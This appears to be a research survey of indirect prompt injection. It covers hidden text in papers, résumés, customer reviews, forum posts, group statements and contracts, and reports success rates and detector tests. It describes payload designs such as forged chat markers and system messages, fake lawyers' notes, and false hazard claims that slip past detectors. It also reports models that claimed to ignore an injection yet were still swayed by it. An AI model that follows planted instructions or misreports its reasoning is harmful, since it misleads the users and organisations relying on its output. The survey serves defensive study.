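Hidden praise raised the share of papers favoured by 46 percentage points on GPT-5-mini but by only 6 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini already favoured 94% of the papers without it, even though Keuper's request had told it that ICLR accepts fewer than 25%, and only 43% of the human ratings were 6 or higher. An author who hides praise for a model like Gemini therefore takes a risk for almost no gain. Gemini was still just as easy to influence as GPT-5-mini, since hidden criticism made both models reject every paper.

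Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek R1 70B and Qwen3 32B hardly reacted to either insertion. But between 56% and 70% of the ratings from these three models were numbers that do not exist on ICLR's scale, such as 4. The models were also bad at following Keuper's own instructions, so their resistance would be of little use to anyone who wanted a review.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested the five wordings of hidden prompts that Lin had found in preprints. They put them into two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The prompts had no measurable effect. In a first trial with one of them, GPT-4o gave the unaltered papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8.0, and the altered ones 8.7 and 8.0. It also kept listing weaknesses, although the prompt had told it not to.

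Collu and colleagues then wrote their own payloads. Across 26 rejected papers, one wording raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.9 to 9.8, and another raised it to 9.0. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they tested on two papers, the two wordings raised the average from 7.2 to 7.8 and 8.2. The payloads began by imitating the markers that separate the speakers in a chat. They were worded as a further part of the reviewer's request, not as an instruction to disregard it.

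The imitated markers seem to have made the payloads more effective. When Collu and colleagues removed them from a related payload, an instruction for GPT-4o to use unusual letters in its review, the success rate on two papers fell from at least 90% to at most 5%. They did not run this test on the payloads that raised ratings, so it is uncertain how much the markers contributed to the higher scores.

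### Why the results disagree

Keuper's simple sentence affected most of the models, but the prompts from real manuscripts had no effect on GPT-4o. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several wordings on several models in *Give a Positive Review Only*, which helps to explain the difference. They copied four prompts from real manuscripts, hid each in 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and had every model review each version three times. The table shows the average ratings.

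| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Order to be positive | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 | 7.58 | 8.45 |
| Recommendation to accept | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 | 7.17 | 6.96 |
| Combination of both | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 | 7.84 | 9.61 |
| Outline of a kind review | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 | 7.19 | 9.05 |
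| Automatically improved text | 9.84 | 10.00 | 6.99 | 8.83 | 9.95 |

No wording from a real manuscript worked best on every model. The combined prompt added 2.8 points on DeepSeek but only 0.2 on GPT-5, which responded more to the detailed outline. The plain order to be positive had no real effect on Gemini or GPT-5. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only that prompt on those two models, they would have reached the same conclusion as Collu and colleagues did about GPT-4o.

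For the last row, a model read the review that a prompt had produced, rewrote the prompt to get a higher rating and repeated this up to three times. The row gives the better of two versions. Only GPT-5's average rating stayed below 7 after these rewrites. An author could do the same before submitting a paper, so a test of prompts already in circulation can greatly underestimate what a patient author could achieve.

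The most puzzling disagreement is over GPT-5-mini. In Keuper's test, it went from favouring 54% of papers to favouring all of them. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had it review 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. When they inserted a general command to write a positive review with no negatives, the average rating rose only from 6.86 to 7.21, and the strengths and weaknesses it listed covered almost exactly the same topics as before.

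Part of the reason is again that the scores had little room to rise. GPT-5-mini had already given an 8 to half of the ICLR papers, and it never gave a 10 to a clean paper or in response to the general command. If 8 was its practical maximum, a general command could have added at most about 1.1 points on average, and this one added roughly a third of that.

The reviewer's own request to the model also differed. Keuper asked for a review and described the scale. Zhu and colleagues supplied an example paper for each rating and told the model to be critical. To see how much such wording matters, they varied it on clean ICLR papers:

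| Reviewer's request | Share of papers rated 8 |
|---|---|
| No example papers | 66% |
| Example papers, be critical | 50% |
| Be the harshest reviewer on the committee | 7% |

This range of 59 percentage points comes from the operator's wording alone. A strict request leaves more room for a payload to raise the rating, but it may also make the model less likely to follow it. Zhu and colleagues did not combine the strictest request with hidden text, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

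The payloads also differed in content. Keuper inserted a request for high scores, whereas Zhu and colleagues' general command called for a positive tone without mentioning the rating. When they demanded a perfect score instead, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases. It also complied in 30% of cases when told to mention only one weakness.

Hidden text can therefore change the words of a review as well as its rating, if it includes instructions for what to change. Keuper found that the part of each review that summarises the paper stayed nearly the same with and without the inserted text. But that text instructed the model to give high scores and put more emphasis on strengths, which a model can do while summarising the paper accurately. The result does not show that summaries are safe from hidden instructions that target them.

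### Rankings of job applicants

Reviewers rate papers one at a time, but recruiters often compare applicants, which changes what a hidden sentence can achieve. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, all with five years of experience. One résumé contained an extra sentence that either praised the applicant in general terms or told the model to rank the applicant first.

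On DeepSeek, each sentence moved the applicant up by a little more than four places on average. On GPT-4o-mini, the praise moved the applicant up by only 0.6 places and the command by 2.4. The largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, because one of ten equal applicants ranks 5.5th on average and cannot do better than first, so DeepSeek must have put the applicant at or near the top almost every time.

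The praise contained no instructions and resembled what honest applicants write about themselves, so a defence that scans for instructions would probably miss it.

Baxi and colleagues then let several applicants add the sentence. On DeepSeek the advantage shrank steadily and came close to zero once about 80% of the applicants did so. They conclude that screening is most vulnerable when manipulation is rare. That is true of the manipulator's gain, but it does not mean that the model has become harder to influence. Suppose that *k* of ten equal applicants add the sentence and the model always puts them first, in random order. Their average rank is then (*k* + 1)/2, and their average gain is

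5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2

This comes to 4.5 places for one applicant, 2.5 for five and 1 for eight. The gain shrinks because the manipulators cannot all be first, even if the model follows every hidden instruction. The applicants who add no instructions lose *k*/2 places each on average. If eight of the ten applicants add them, the other two drop by an average of four places, to the bottom of the list.

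The command also raised the rank of weaker applicants. In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. The command moved a less experienced applicant up by 6.5 places on DeepSeek and 2.6 on GPT-4o-mini. If DeepSeek otherwise ranked the more experienced applicants first, the others would average eighth place, so the command would move one of them to between first and second. Praise alone was less reliable here. It improved a less experienced applicant's rank in 41% of rounds on DeepSeek and had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini.

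All the résumés used the same template and differed only in fields related to experience. Real applicants differ in many more ways, which could make a single sentence matter less. But a recruiter with several hundred applications has many nearly equal candidates around the cut-off, where moving up one or two places can decide who gets an interview.

### Older and newer models

The 2025 experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Even the June 2026 résumé study relied partly on GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024. These studies' exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to current products.

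There are signs that models are getting better at resisting hidden instructions. When Zhu and colleagues demanded a perfect score, GPT-4o-mini complied in 57% of cases and the newer GPT-5-mini in 30%. When they demanded that the model list only one weakness, the rates were 81% and 30%. Grok and Kimi followed every instruction in the 2025 test of uploaded files, but in June 2026 both refused the one on the earbuds page and warned the user about it. However, those two tests used different instructions, and the later one was run only once.

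In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models, released between July 2024 and May 2026, on 898 papers. They used a remapped font to hide an instruction to write a positive review. Of the papers each model had rated below 8 without the instruction, GPT-5.4 gave 9.5% a higher rating with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 9% to 13% a higher rating, depending on the conference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model tested, raised its ratings for 74% to 79%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was released a year earlier. Newer models are therefore not always more resistant.

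Some of the increases on the more resistant models may be due to chance. Commercial models can give slightly different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, and Li and colleagues counted the ratings that rose without subtracting those that fell. The high percentages for Gemini also exclude papers that it had already rated 8 or higher. Gemini 3 Flash had rated only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8. The hidden instruction raised 62.6% of those to 8 or more, about 8% of all the papers.

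Li and colleagues also tested variations of the hidden instruction on Gemini 3 Flash. The wording made the largest difference, and the strongest version almost completely determined the rating. Repeating the instruction did not consistently help. Placing it at the end of the paper raised 91% of the low ratings, more than any other position. But Zhu and colleagues found only small differences between positions on GPT-5-mini, where the first page was slightly more effective. An organisation therefore cannot protect itself by checking only the beginning or the end of a document.

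Models also differ widely in how easily they are manipulated when the attacker wants an action instead of a false answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 leading models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and every model failed at least once.

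However, a model that resists hidden instructions in one task can fail to resist them in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most resistant models in Li and colleagues' experiments on paper reviews, but it gave the false invoice amount in all ten of Gibney's runs. The hidden text in the papers asked for a favourable opinion, while the hidden text in the email supplied false facts for the summary and was nearly as long as the visible message. Gibney's program also gave the model no instructions except to summarise the email.

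## Experiments on customer reviews and collected opinions

A company that collects customer feedback usually wants an overall picture, and a single person can hardly distort an ordinary average. Suppose a product has 200 ratings with an average of 3.2 stars. One extra five-star rating raises the average to (200 × 3.2 + 5) / 201, or about 3.21. Raising it to 4.0 would take 160 extra five-star ratings.

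When a language model summarises 200 written reviews, the software puts them all into one prompt, and nothing fixes how much each review counts. If someone adds a review that tells the model to call the product excellent, and the model obeys, that one review can in principle change the whole summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this threat for a program that summarises reviews of products such as toasters. The program can't buy anything or use any tools, but an instruction in one review could still make it promote a product or discredit its rivals.

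A large amount of honest text may not stop a payload from working. In the long-document tests by Liu and colleagues, a short payload worked at the beginning, middle and end of inputs of up to tens of thousands of tokens. Two hundred 50-word reviews would fall within that range. However, the tests used small open models and did not include customer reviews, where many of the other texts may contradict the payload.

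### One altered document out of 40

Paeng tested how much altering one document in a collection can change a model's recommendations. Each model received 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds (31 blog posts and nine product pages) and had to recommend two products. Four documents were about the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, one of which Paeng altered. Without any documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended these earbuds in 100 attempts each, so any recommendation of them in the experiment must have come from the documents. The whole study included more than 4,500 runs on seven models.

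In the injection-only condition, the altered document contained an instruction for the model to recommend the Edifier earbuds, which made the document about 10% longer. The persuasion-only condition used emotional praise, claims to be the latest product and a self-awarded first place, but no instruction. In the combined condition, Paeng used both, added a sensational opening and made the document three times as long. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds were among the two recommended products.

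| Model | Unaltered | Persuasion only | Injection only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The payload alone more than doubled the recommendation rate on GPT-4o-mini but cut it from 54% to 8% on Opus. It had no clear effect on Haiku. In a lengthened document, the payload also raised the rate on three GPT-5 models, for example from 24% to 82% on GPT-5.4.

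The 8% is a better measure of the instruction's effect than the 0% on Opus, because the 0% comes from the combined condition, in which Paeng changed much more than the payload.

None of the Claude models refused to answer in any of these runs, but they recommended other earbuds instead. Apple, Samsung and Sony products took 87 of the 100 recommended places in the 50 combined runs on Opus. A shopper would have seen an ordinary answer naming well-known brands, with no sign that a planted text had caused one product to be left out.

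To check whether Opus had simply disregarded the altered document, Paeng replaced it with a review of a brand outside the comparison, which left three unaltered Edifier documents. Opus then recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28% of runs, a drop of 26 percentage points. The payload alone had lowered the rate by 46 points, and the combined changes by 54. On Opus, the altered document therefore harmed the brand more than removing it did, apparently because it also weakened the effect of the three unaltered ones.

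The evidence for this is much weaker on Sonnet. Its rate was 8% both with the document removed and with the payload alone, as one would expect if the model ignored the altered text. The rate in the combined condition was 2%, but that is one run out of 50 instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Paeng repeated the combined condition with two better-known brands. On Opus, the rate for Apple's earbuds fell from 76% to 42%. Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which may be due to chance. On Sonnet neither rate changed clearly, and on Haiku both rose. Altering an Apple document had no clear effect on how often any of the three Claude models recommended Edifier, so it did not seem to make the models rely less on the collection as a whole.

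In another test, Paeng required Opus to check each document for injections before making a recommendation. Opus identified the payload in every run, and in 96% of runs it also wrote that it would ignore the payload and judge the product on its merits. Yet it recommended the product in only 4% of runs, compared with 72% when it reasoned step by step about the unaltered documents. A model's written assurance that it has ignored an injection is therefore poor evidence that the injection did not affect the result.

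Instructions from the operator only partly restored the original rate of 54% on Opus. A warning to ignore injections raised the rate from 8% to 20%, and a request to judge by specifications such as battery life and price raised it to 36%.

### Harming a competitor

Paeng did not test whether a competitor could exploit this reaction by getting the payload in front of a live assistant. The experiment does cover how the model would respond if one did. The recommendation rates would be the same whether the brand or its rival wrote the payload, because the model receives the same text.

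Customer reviews may make that easier, because a company can post a review of a competitor's product without access to the competitor's website. But the attacker would need to know which model processes the reviews, because a payload that hurt the competitor on Claude Opus could double the competitor's recommendations on GPT-4o-mini.

The experiment also does not show how general the effect is. It covered one type of product in one language, with the same 40 documents throughout. With 50 runs, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not show whether a different payload has the same effect. Paeng also put all the documents into the prompt, whereas a live assistant first searches for documents and selects some of them. Paeng suspects that differences in safety training explain why the Claude and GPT models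 reacted differently, but the models come from only two companies and differ in many other ways.

An attacker can also discredit a competitor by claiming that its product or website is unsafe. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) describes this attack and tests related ones on live search assistants. The researchers published web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from established brands. A payload raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones. Because their pages did not rank highly in ordinary searches, the researchers had to name their own website in the question. The experiment therefore shows what a payload can do after it reaches the model, but not how often it would reach it.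 They reported the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections.

They also let several sellers attack at once. With four competing products, each seller gained by adding a payload, whatever the others did. But when all four did so, the assistants recommended every product less often than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. It can happen here because a search assistant can leave out every seller, whereas someone always comes first in the résumé rankings that Baxi and colleagues studied.

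### Reviews in online shops

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) put instructions into product reviews in a simulated shop. An agent had to find and buy a suitable product for each of 500 requests. The shop's data contained no reviews, so GPT-4o wrote them. For each request, the researchers picked a random review of the right product and added an instruction meant to stop the agent from buying it.

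The researchers counted only products that the agent had chosen in at least three of five runs without an attack. An attack succeeded if the agent opened the product's page but chose something else in at least three of five runs with the attack. When a separate model reduced each review to two numbers and the agent saw only the medians, the success rate fell to zero.

Instructions planted in a review can also make an agent write false feedback. In one scenario from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the user wanted to post a five-star review. An existing review contained a fake policy update that told the agent to post one star instead and report that it had posted five. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes a similar test with a review disguised as a safety alert. The review claims that the product is contaminated and that bots wrote the positive reviews, and it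 asks AI assistants to repeat the warning in reviews they write. If such an attack works, the shop's data will contain a negative review from a real customer's account, and later summaries will include it as genuine feedback.

An invented warning may work without an instruction to the model. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested a few ordinary-looking reviews that described made-up hazards, such as a lapsed certification, and did not address the model. Agents ruled out the honest providers and chose the attacker's provider about as often as they did with explicit instructions. Most detectors look for commands, which these reviews don't contain. When two injection detectors screened the text, the false warnings succeeded 1.7 to 4.4 times as often as the instructions.

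Such warnings resemble ordinary fake reviews more than prompt injections, but when an agent picks a provider on its own, nobody has a chance to check whether the certification has really lapsed.

Tests on released shopping assistants are rarer. Amazon's assistant Rufus draws on product details, customer reviews and web data, and the security company Tenable warned that manipulated reviews could bias its answers. Screenshots from September 2024 in Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* show Rufus suggesting Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola. Tenable planted no text in Amazon's reviews or product pages, because this could have harmed customers and would have broken Amazon's rules, so the Pepsi answer presumably came from what the testers typed into the chat. It shows that users could steer Rufus, but not that one customer's review could change the answers other shoppers receive. Tenable reported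 the weakness to Amazon in August 2024. Amazon replied that it already knew of the problem, which was still unfixed when Tenable published its findings.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) comes closer to testing planted text in a released product. The researchers put a merchant's false claim on a web page that listed two products, and Google's Gemini assistant changed its recommendation after fetching the page. It never did so after fetching a control page that listed the same products without the claim. When the researchers pasted the same sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. An organisation that tests its own software by pasting suspicious text into a chat window could therefore wrongly conclude that the software is safe.

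A more expensive Gemini model identified the claim as an attack in one trial, but followed it in 11 of the other 12 trials on that page. The claim was in a seller's listing, so it is unknown whether the assistant would be as likely to follow one in a customer review.

### Short comments planted on Reddit

Companies also study opinions that people post elsewhere, such as in forums. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines whether a short comment posted there can influence deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. The Cornell Tech researchers found that differently worded questions on a topic often led the agents to the same few pages, so running many searches may limit the influence of any single page less than one might expect.

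Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open systems that used GPT-4o-mini to write text. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users supply the content. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about a product comparison.

For the main attack, they chose the user-written page that each system retrieved most often for a topic and added about 13 words to the short excerpt that the search engine returned. The words recommended an invented product or business but did not address the model. To avoid misleading real people, they posted nothing online. Their software inserted the words only when a system's own search had found the page.

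The attack had to pass two stages. The search had to return the altered page, and the report then had to name the invented product:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, given that the page was returned)

| System | Page returned | Named, if returned | Named in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

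The reports named the invented product only when the search had returned the altered page, so the raw success rate here measures the effect of the planted words, as it does for Roose's planted claim about orphanages on the moon.

The excerpts were about 25 words long, so the planted words made up a large part of each. In another test, the systems read whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. These words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the systems retrieved. When the systems found an altered thread, 30% to 53% of their reports still named the invented product.

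Success depended on the topic. When the altered page appeared in the search results, an invented roadside assistance service was included in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency was included in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while the models may scrutinise an unknown currency more closely.

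Another test used 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. The simulated search returned the planted text for 99 questions, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named a supplement that does not exist. The overall rate was lower than in the main test because the search returned the planted text less often. When it did return the text, 46% of reports named the product, a share similar to that in the main test.

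An editor would find it hard to spot the altered reports, because they were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. The planted text was also slightly more fluent than ordinary forum comments, so a filter for odd language would tend to remove the genuine comments first.

The success rates do not apply directly to the best-known commercial services. Zhang and colleagues only counted which sources OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products cited and did not attack either product, as the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) also notes. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but only three of OpenAI's 748, which suggests that the two services differ greatly in exposure, although a service might also read pages it does not cite.

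### Statements meant to represent a group

Some experiments in digital democracy use a model to draft a consensus statement from many people's opinions. If one participant takes over the statement, it misrepresents everyone else. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), tests how easily this happens. The opinions come from a 2023 experiment in the UK, in which groups of about five people answered policy questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. The tests covered 62 questions, with three to six opinions per group.

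Each attack replaced one participant's opinion with a payload that argued for or against the policy, using one of five approaches: a direct order, a claim that agreement was impossible, an emotional appeal, a false authority or made-up statistics. Seven small models drafted the statements, which a trained classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous.

Models can misjudge a group's opinion even without an attack, so the analysis included only cases in which the statement drafted from the original opinions matched the majority view. This left 35,521 pairs of clean and altered statements. The misalignment rate is the share of pairs in which the label changed.

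| Statement without the attack | Direction of the payload | Changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | For the policy | 79.2% |
| Disagreement | For the policy | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Against the policy | 49.2% |
| Agreement | Against the policy | 35.3% |

Ambiguous statements were the easiest to change, but they usually reflect a divided group, which is when people most need an accurate account of the group's views. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false authorities or invented statistics, so the models seem to have treated the payloads more as instructions than as arguments. On nearly all the models, payloads matching the positions of right-wing unionist parties were more effective than those matching the positions of left-wing pro-independence parties.

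These rates probably overstate the payloads' effect, because each attack also removed a genuine opinion. In a group split three to two, replacing one majority opinion with even harmless text produces a tie.

The thesis's tests of a defence suggest that such side effects were large. On Llama 3.1 8B, the misalignment rate without a defence was 57.9%. A detector replaced 99.3% of the payloads with a note that an opinion had been deleted, and it flagged none of the genuine opinions. Yet the rate fell only to 47.7%, even with an adjustment for the missing participant. Most of the misalignment must therefore have had causes other than the payloads. One is probably that untrained models are bad at counting opinions, as Gudiño-Rosero points out.

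The payloads did have a real effect, however. Under one kind of payload, 79.2% of ambiguous statements changed to agreement, and under the other, 49.2% changed to disagreement. These shares add up to 128.4%. If the payloads' content had made no difference, changes to agreement and to disagreement would each have been about equally common under both kinds, and the two shares could have added up to at most 100%.

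The defence had two further steps. The first replaced each opinion with a label and a short list of reasons, which lowered the misalignment rate to 41.6%. The second used additional training to teach the model to list each participant's position and count the positions before writing the statement, which lowered the rate to 20.2%.

More than half of the improvement came from that last step. Two training methods that teach models to resist injections, but not to count, only got down to 46 to 47%. An untrained model with a calculator for the count did better, at 29.6%. Counting helps because it gives each opinion the same weight, as an average of star ratings does automatically.

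The complete defence also changed the label of about 15% of statements without an attack. The detector's near-perfect score applies to 40 prewritten payloads in plain language. Gudiño-Rosero expects attackers to study any published detector and write texts that evade it.

### Surveys, support tickets and app reviews

No published experiment appears to have put a hidden instruction into a batch of real survey answers, support tickets or app reviews and measured how the overall result changed. The closest test on tickets is a small pilot in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, obeyed instructions presented as part of a support ticket in 44 of 60 attempts (73%). The pilot did not test whether the model misreported what a large number of customers had written.

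The consensus experiments are only a rough guide to surveys. One participant in a group of five supplies 20% of the opinions, compared with 0.5% for one respondent among 200. A clear majority also gave some protection in those experiments, and a large survey may have a clear majority on many questions. But the altered document in the earbud experiment made up only 2.5% of the collection and still changed the recommendations of several models. Neither study varied the number of honest texts to find out when, if ever, they outweigh a payload.

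How the software divides up the work probably matters at least as much as the number of respondents. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used models to sort German survey answers into categories, sending each answer to the model separately. A payload could then falsify only the category of its own answer, which with 201 answers would change any category's share by at most half a percentage point. The software would remove this protection if it later gave a model all the original answers together and asked for the main themes.

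A company can have a model process support tickets both separately and together. When the model rates the urgency of each ticket separately, a customer can move their own ticket up the queue by hiding an instruction in it, much as an applicant can with a CV. If the company also has a model summarise all the week's tickets in one prompt, the same customer could influence what managers read about everyone else's complaints.

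## Tests on contracts and other legal texts

The opposing party often writes the whole contract, whereas someone who plants an instruction in a batch of customer reviews controls only a small part of what the model reads. The party that drafted the contract may also prefer that the other side's software miss some of the terms it is searching for.

Contracts normally contain commands with words such as "shall" and "notwithstanding" (which lets one clause override others), so the opposing party can write an instruction to the AI as a visible clause instead of hiding it.

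### Twelve payloads for one question

Suppose a customer drafts a contract that requires a software supplier to keep its service running 99.9% of the time and to pay a penalty for every failure. The supplier has a language model check the draft and asks, among other things, whether it contains service-level commitments, meaning measurable targets like the 99.9%. The correct answer is yes, but the customer would gain from a "no", because the supplier might then sign without allowing for the penalties.

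In their November 2026 study, Heimann and colleagues wrote twelve payloads for a question of this kind:

| Type | What the passage does | Result the drafter wants |
|---|---|---|
| Open override (2 payloads) | Orders the model to drop its instructions and give a fixed answer | "No", or no answer |
| Forged system message | Imitates a notice from the review software that an earlier step has settled the question | "No" |
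| Forged end of document | Imitates the markers around the contract, so that the next lines look like the operator's request | "No" |
| Drafting note | Imitates a leftover comment between lawyers on what review tools should record | "No" |
| Instruction worded as a clause (2 payloads) | Has the parties agree on what an AI reviewer will report | "No", or no answer |
| Restriction of sources | Names one section as the only one a summary may cite on the subject | An answer based on that section alone |
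| Instruction to omit | Declares the subject outside the review and tells the reader to leave it out | No answer |
| Claim that the point is settled (2 payloads) | States that lawyers for both sides have already dealt with it | "No", or no answer |
| Claim that the subject is out of scope | States that the terms are in a separate letter and not part of the review | No answer |

If an instruction restricts the model to a section that does not contain the text it was asked to find, the model may answer "no" and support it with an accurate citation, even though the instruction does not specify an answer.

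Some of these passages resemble innocent text in real legal documents. Real drafts contain leftover notes between lawyers, which could mislead a model even if nobody intended them to. Parties also put terms in separate letters, and a supplier's lawyer would want to know about such a letter. The statement about a letter does harm when the model treats it as a reason to ignore the 99.9% target in the contract itself.

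The claims in the last two rows don't instruct the model to do anything. Heimann and colleagues put them in a separate category because detectors are meant to find instructions, but the researchers expect a sophisticated opponent to prefer such claims.

### Eleven detectors on 1,193 contracts

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, who work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven injection detectors from other developers. They used 683 confidential contracts from a live review service and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US financial regulator. The researchers also released their payloads, so others can check the results on the public contracts.

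Most of the detectors read a contract in passages of 512 tokens, roughly a page. The researchers counted a contract as flagged if any passage scored above the detector's standard threshold. They first ran the detectors on the unaltered contracts to measure false alarms and then inserted each payload into 60 contracts from each collection.

Detector scores depended heavily on the contract being tested. For the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the contract explained 95.5% of the variation in scores on the public collection, and the payload explained 0.1%. Comparing altered contracts with unrelated clean ones would therefore have mostly measured differences between the contracts themselves. The researchers instead compared each altered contract with its own clean copy and calculated how often the altered one scored higher. Random guessing would score the altered contract higher in 50%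 of pairs.

They also inserted two harmless passages to see whether the detectors reacted to the edit itself. One was an ordinary clause about how to send notices. The other instructed AI reviewers to mention the contract's effective date, which would not falsify anything.

| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Payload scored above clean copy (public) | Harmless insertion scored above clean copy (public) |
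|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 56% | 46% |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 65% | 57% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 52% | 50% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 65% | 48% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 89% | 73% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 80% | 55% |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 68% | 46% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 66% | 53% |
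| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 51% | 48% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Search for five text patterns | 0.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt | 1.7% | 5.0% | 97% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt | 0% | 0% | 100% | 69% |

The payload column covers the nine payloads that contain an instruction. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but only because it flagged almost nothing, and it could not tell altered contracts from clean ones. DistilBERT and deepset flagged every public contract, so their alarms don't help identify altered ones.

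The text search looks for well-known attack phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It caught two of the nine hidden instructions and wrongly flagged two of the 683 private contracts. None of the eleven detectors beat it on both detection and false alarms. This shows the weakness of the detectors more than the strength of the search, which anyone can evade by choosing other words.

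A detector may do well in one test and badly in another. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of contracts, PIGuard caught 31% of the instructions in the public contracts but only 5% in the private ones. The researchers also rewrote the instructions to target a question about confidentiality and inserted them into the same private contracts. ProtectAI v2 scored the altered contract higher in 77% of pairs, up from 37%, while deepset's rate fell from 83% to 63%.

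### How false alarms add up over a contract

Each additional passage gives a detector another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a contract of *n* passages is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The median contract in both collections had 13 passages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of passages, its chance of a false alarm on a contract of that length is 1 − 0.99^13, or about 12%. For the longest public contract, which had 152 passages, the chance is about 78%. To wrongly flag only 1% of 13-passage contracts, a detector could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 passages.

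ProtectAI v2 flagged 61% of the private contracts, but it need not have mistaken most legal language for an attack. For a contract of 13 passages, an error rate of about 7% per passage would be enough to produce that figure.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain contracts because passages in the same contract share a style. The mistakes are therefore not independent, and fewer contracts are affected than the formula predicts. Long contracts still have a higher risk. Heimann and colleagues point out that a party could get slower or worse service just because its contracts are long or heavily formatted.

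Adding up does not explain every bad result, because DistilBERT and deepset flagged almost any piece of contract text once it reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence.

### What the detectors react to

To find out what raises a detector's score, the researchers generated 504 sentences covering six purposes, each in several wordings. Five purposes were harmful, such as reporting a false answer or leaving something out, and one was harmless.

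Whether a sentence asked for something harmful made little difference to how often most detectors flagged it. Wolf Defender flagged harmful sentences 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but no other detector had a gap of more than 14 points. An explicit order to ignore earlier instructions had a much stronger effect. In the eight detectors whose scores had room to rise, placing this order before the sentence raised scores by 0.46 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ProtectAI v2, an ordinary "notwithstanding" opening had the same effect as the order, which probably explains some of its false alarms on contracts.

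Contracts rarely contain instructions to AI systems, so a sentence that gives one is suspicious. Yet seven of the eleven detectors gave a sentence a lower score when it named an AI system than when it was addressed to "you", although for some the difference was tiny.

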